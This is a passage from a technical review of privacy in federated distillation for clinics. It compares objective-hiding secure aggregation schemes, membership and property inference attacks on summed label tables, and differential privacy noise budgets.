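With hard labels modulo 7, a four-class vector takes 12 bits, so the totals are about 3.0 and 1.5 MB for all the clinics together. Both are smaller than one LoRA adapter. The larger burden is computation, since each clinic has to fine-tune ten models. With a single objective and no need to hide anything, the construction with the smaller total would need only 125,000 vectors.

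The formulas don't count the queries. A fresh query for every question would add 300,000 vectors to the simple construction and 250,000 to the lower-communication one. The authority could instead reuse one query for all questions, which would add almost no communication and reveal nothing new to any single clinic. The lower-communication construction needs answers from all five clinics, while the simple one still works if two clinics go offline after the sharing stage.

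In its basic form, the more efficient construction also lets the authority learn too much. The coefficient of $x^3$ in the answer curve is $k_1 S_1 + k_2 S_2$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the authority's own random numbers and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the topic and urgency sums for the second question in the pair. The authority knows everything in this expression except $S_2$, so it can nearly always solve for $S_2$. With ten objectives, it would learn only a linear combination of the nine other sums.

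To prevent this, Egger and colleagues have the clients agree on random numbers that the federator doesn't know. Each client adds to its answer the value of a random polynomial built from these numbers. The polynomial has no terms in the positions of the wanted sums, so it scrambles only the other coefficients. If even one client gave the numbers to the federator, the protection would be lost.

### When only some clients serve each objective

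Fine-tuning for every objective is expensive, so the general scheme assigns each objective to only $\rho$ of the $n$ clients. It has separate limits for two kinds of collusion: up to $z_s$ clients may pool what they know to learn others' labels, and up to $z_q$ may do so to learn the objective. One polynomial then holds $(\rho - z_s - z_q + 1)/2$ questions. The efficiency of each stage is its rate, the size of the wanted sum divided by the size of everything sent:

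$$R_{\text{share}} = \frac{\rho - z_s - z_q + 1}{2T\rho(\rho-1)}, \qquad R_{\text{query}} = \frac{\rho - z_s - z_q + 1}{2n}.$$

With $\rho = n = 5$, ten objectives and one colluder of each kind, the rates are 1/100 and 2/5, the same as in the lower-overhead construction. If only three clinics serve each objective, a clinic trains six models on average instead of ten, and the total falls to 650,000 vectors. But each sum then covers only three clinics, so it is easier to trace a feature of the sum to one of them.

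Each polynomial must hold at least one question, so $z_s + z_q$ can be at most $\rho - 1$. Five clinics can therefore withstand two colluders of each kind, which requires 2,050,000 vectors.

When clients serve different objectives, their answers no longer lie on one curve. Egger and colleagues solve this with fixed weights. For three clients at the points 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 1/2, −1 and 1/2, so the weighted values of any constant or straight line add up to zero. The scheme arranges the answers so that the unwanted terms cancel in this way and the wanted sum remains. Clients that never trained for the wanted objective still have to answer, because otherwise the choice of clients would reveal the objective.

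The formula for hiding the other sums seems to contain a mistake in this general setting. It adds the clients' random polynomial without the weights, so the random numbers don't cancel when the federator adds up the answers. The clients could fix this by choosing random numbers, one per client, that cancel in the federator's sums.

Egger and colleagues also find that the new scheme needs more communication than an adapted version of an older retrieval scheme when every client serves every objective. By their formulas, ten clients with ten objectives and one colluder of each kind would send about 124 vectors per question with the adapted scheme and 202 with the new one.

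The protocol uses one round because clients that received an updated model every round could infer the task from how the model changed, even if every message hid the task. Repeating the sharing would also multiply the amount of communication.

Repeated sharing also exposes the clients' data. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) cites an attack on model updates that, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, identified 25.3% of training-set members from a client's updates over many rounds, but only 0.18% from a single snapshot.

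### What the protocol guarantees

Egger and colleagues define three privacy guarantees. Data privacy from clients means that the messages received by up to $z_s$ colluding clients reveal nothing about the other clients' labels beyond what the colluders could infer from their own. Objective-hiding means that everything that up to $z_q$ colluding clients see is statistically independent of the federator's choice of objective. Data privacy from the federator means that the answers reveal nothing about the clients' labels beyond the sum for the chosen objective. The guarantees hold even against an adversary with unlimited computing power.

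The definitions don't limit what the sum reveals, and they don't cover a federator that colludes with a client. Egger and colleagues leave differential privacy, clients that drop out and malicious clients to later work.

Hiding the objective prevents the clinics from checking what the authority fetches, a side effect the definitions also don't cover. If the authority sent a new query for each question, it could collect topic sums for half of the questions and urgency sums for the other half, and no single clinic would notice. An honest-but-curious authority wouldn't do this, but requiring one query for all questions would remove the option.

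The paper, published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2025, includes no model training. It uses the fine-tuning of language models only as an illustration, and its plots show communication volumes and rates. It therefore does not show how accurate the federator's model would be or how well an attack on the summed labels would work.

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SVAFD*, did build and test a secure aggregation protocol for federated distillation. Their clients split their logits into coded shares, exchange them directly and add up what they receive, and the server decodes the total. The server also has to prove that it combined the shares correctly, because Wen and colleagues assume it may cheat. They tried the protocol on four federated distillation systems, mostly against attacks that corrupt the shared logits. They designed it to tolerate clients that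 drop out, which Egger and colleagues leave open. For a plain sum, the underlying coding method requires

$$D + K + Z \le N,$$

where $N$ is the number of clients, $D$ the number that may drop out, $K$ the number of pieces into which each client splits its data, and $Z$ the number that may collude. Five clinics that split their data into two pieces and guard against one colluder could lose two clinics and still recover the sum. Guarding against two colluders would leave room to lose only one.

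### What the sum still reveals

Hiding the separate tables can greatly reduce what the server learns about each site. *PVBRF-ID* (2026) tested this on intrusion detectors that an oil company's sites trained jointly. When the sites sent plain updates, the server's estimates of each site's class mix had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true mix. When each site split its update into shares for two servers, estimates from one server's shares had a correlation of 0.00. If the two servers colluded, they could estimate the class mix as well as from plain updates.

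The sum can still expose individuals. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) explains why for institutions that jointly analyse immune cells. Secure aggregation hides each institution's contribution, but the merged result tends to fit the data of people who were included more closely than other people's data, and a membership test can use that difference.

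Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, attacked a single sum of model updates. In their attack, the server knows the starting model and simulates 25,000 client updates to learn how such updates vary. It then treats the sum of the other clients' updates as random noise and tests which of two candidate updates the target client sent. On a table of census records, with a 210-parameter model and 60 to 90 clients, the rates of mistaking each candidate for the other could both be as low as 0.5% at the same time. Adding clients improved privacy only slightly. On handwritten digits, with a 7,850-parameter model, the error rates were even lower.

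The attack works because each entry of the vector adds evidence. Ngo and colleagues show that the distance between the two most distinguishable updates, in standard deviations of the noise, is at least about $2\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of entries and $n$ the number of other clients. On the census data, $d/n$ was between 2 and 4. A table of four-class soft labels for 10,000 questions has 30,000 free entries, and for each clinic there are four other clinics, so $d/n$ is 7,500.

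However, "membership" here means which of two whole updates a client sent, not whether one record was in its data. One patient's message changes a table far less than replacing the whole table would, so the result shows that summing can't hide a clinic's table as a whole, but not that it exposes every patient. The earlier rough calculation for averages also applies to sums, so with five clinics a single message has moderate protection.

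Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved a more reassuring result in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* The information that a sum of gradients reveals about one client's data has an upper limit, which shrinks roughly as $1/N$ with the number of clients $N$. In their image experiments with 20 clients, less than 5% of the information in a batch of data leaked.

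The two results are compatible because Elkordy and colleagues measure average information, while Ngo and colleagues measure the worst case. The main term of the limit is $\frac{d}{2}\log_2\frac{N}{N-1}$ bits, which also depends on the ratio of entries to clients. If it carried over to label tables, it would be about 4,800 bits for five clinics and 440 for fifty. Both are far more than the one bit needed to reveal membership. The theory also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same source, but the clinics do not.

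With hard labels and few clients, the sum can reveal every client's label, as when all five clinics choose "appointment" and the sum is 5. This does little harm, since the authority could have guessed a unanimous answer. If the sum is 4, the authority can't tell which clinic disagreed unless it can guess from what it knows about the clinics. A class that only one clinic knows is as exposed in the sum as in the average.

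Comparing two sums can expose a clinic's whole table of labels. On the rash question, the soft labels of all five clinics add up to 2.60, 0.50, 1.40 and 0.50. If clinic 3 leaves and the authority collects the labels again, it gets 2.50, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.40. The difference, 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.10, is clinic 3's label. The subtraction is exact only if the other clinics reuse their old models, but small changes from retraining would hide little. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) warns of the same problem among pharmaceutical companies, where an attacker could attribute a training record to the company that joined or left.

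Attacks across many rounds work in a similar way. In *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023), the attacker combines evidence from different rounds to separate the clients' contributions to the aggregated updates. The attack works better on a few well-chosen features of the updates than on the whole vector. It needs more than one round, so it can't be used on a single summed table.

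Colluding clinics can subtract their own labels from the sum. If two of the five share their tables with the authority, the remaining sum covers only three clinics, and if four do, what remains is the fifth clinic's table. Kanpak and colleagues keep even the total number of examples per class encrypted, because all clients but one could otherwise subtract their own counts and learn the last client's class mix.

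### Adding noise to the sum

Differential privacy can limit what the sum reveals, and secure aggregation lets the clinics split the required noise. *DP-Hype* (2025) explains that if the sum needs Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, each of $n$ clients can add noise with variance $\sigma^2/n$ before the secure sum, and these variances add up to $\sigma^2$. One clinic's share of the noise would be too weak to protect its own table, but secure aggregation hides each table from everyone else.

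If every clinic had to protect its own table instead, each would add the full noise, and the sum would contain $\sqrt n$ times as much, which is 2.2 times for five clinics and 10 times for a hundred. Capano and colleagues mention a Google telemetry system that added noise to each user's report and failed to detect a common signal among a million users despite billions of reports. For next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Google instead adds up masked, noisy updates from many phones.

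The noise has to consist of whole numbers to fit the modular arithmetic. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021) uses a whole-number version of Gaussian noise. The sum of several such noise terms doesn't follow exactly the same kind of distribution, but it is extremely close. The sharing stage of Egger and colleagues' protocol only performs addition, so this noise should pass through it unchanged. The authority fetches the sum for only one objective, so the other nine tables would use none of the privacy budget.

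Colluding clinics can subtract their own noise as well as their labels, as *Distributed HDMM* (2025) points out for corrupted clients in general. If two of five clinics do so, three fifths of the noise variance remains. To compensate, each clinic can add noise of variance $\sigma^2/3$, which makes the standard deviation of the total noise 1.3 times as large. To guard against four colluders, each clinic must add the full $\sigma^2$, which cancels the reduction in noise.

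Letting the server add the noise is worse. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) shows that the server could then collude with all but one of the clients to recover the remaining client's update without noise.

The main obstacle for the clinics is the amount of noise. At ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of about 0.6 times the largest change it must hide. Replacing one clinic's whole table of hard labels can change 20,000 entries by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt{20{,}000} \approx 141$, so each count, which is between 0 and 5, needs noise with a standard deviation of about 86. If the clinics split 80 to 20 between two classes, about 400 clinics would be needed for the gap between their counts to be twice as large as the typical noise in that gap.

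With only 100 public questions, the noise falls to about 8.6 and the number of clinics needed falls to about 40. The same noise would protect individual messages in a table of 10,000 questions if one message could change at most 100 labels, but that limit is unproved. Five clinics couldn't use these sums, because a vote of 4 to 1 has a gap of only 3, which is smaller than the noise. The noise also widens the range of possible sums, so the modulus would have to grow from 7 to about 80, which takes 7 bits per entry instead of 3.

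Releasing less than the full sum helps too. In *SEDML* (2021), clients split their votes into shares for several servers, which add Gaussian noise and find the highest count without seeing any of the counts. To pick the larger of two hidden counts $a$ and $b$, the servers compute a hidden bit $e$, which is 1 if $a < b$ and 0 otherwise. They then compute $(1-e)a + eb$. With counts of 4 and 1, $e$ is 0 and the result is 4. The servers learn only whether the clients agree strongly enough on a question. PATE requires a trusted vote counter, and the servers can fill that role as long as they don't collude. With only five clinics, though, the noise would still be too large for so few votes.

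The clinics could instead fine-tune with differential privacy and then use secure aggregation. Each clinic's guarantee would hold no matter how many others colluded, because the noise is already in its model, and the clinics wouldn't need to limit how many labels one message can change. But they couldn't divide the noise between them, so each would bear the full loss of accuracy.

Kanpak and colleagues do not release any sum. Each client fine-tunes a language model, keeps its adapter and uploads an encrypted update of the final layer. The server adds these updates without decrypting them, and anyone who queries the combined model gets only a predicted class. On four text tasks and one image task, accuracy was 61% to 79%, compared with 20% to 48% for a client that trained alone. The system kept 85% to 96% of the accuracy of an openly released model. However, one query took between 56 and 255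 seconds even with a graphics processor, and the health authority would never have a model of its own.
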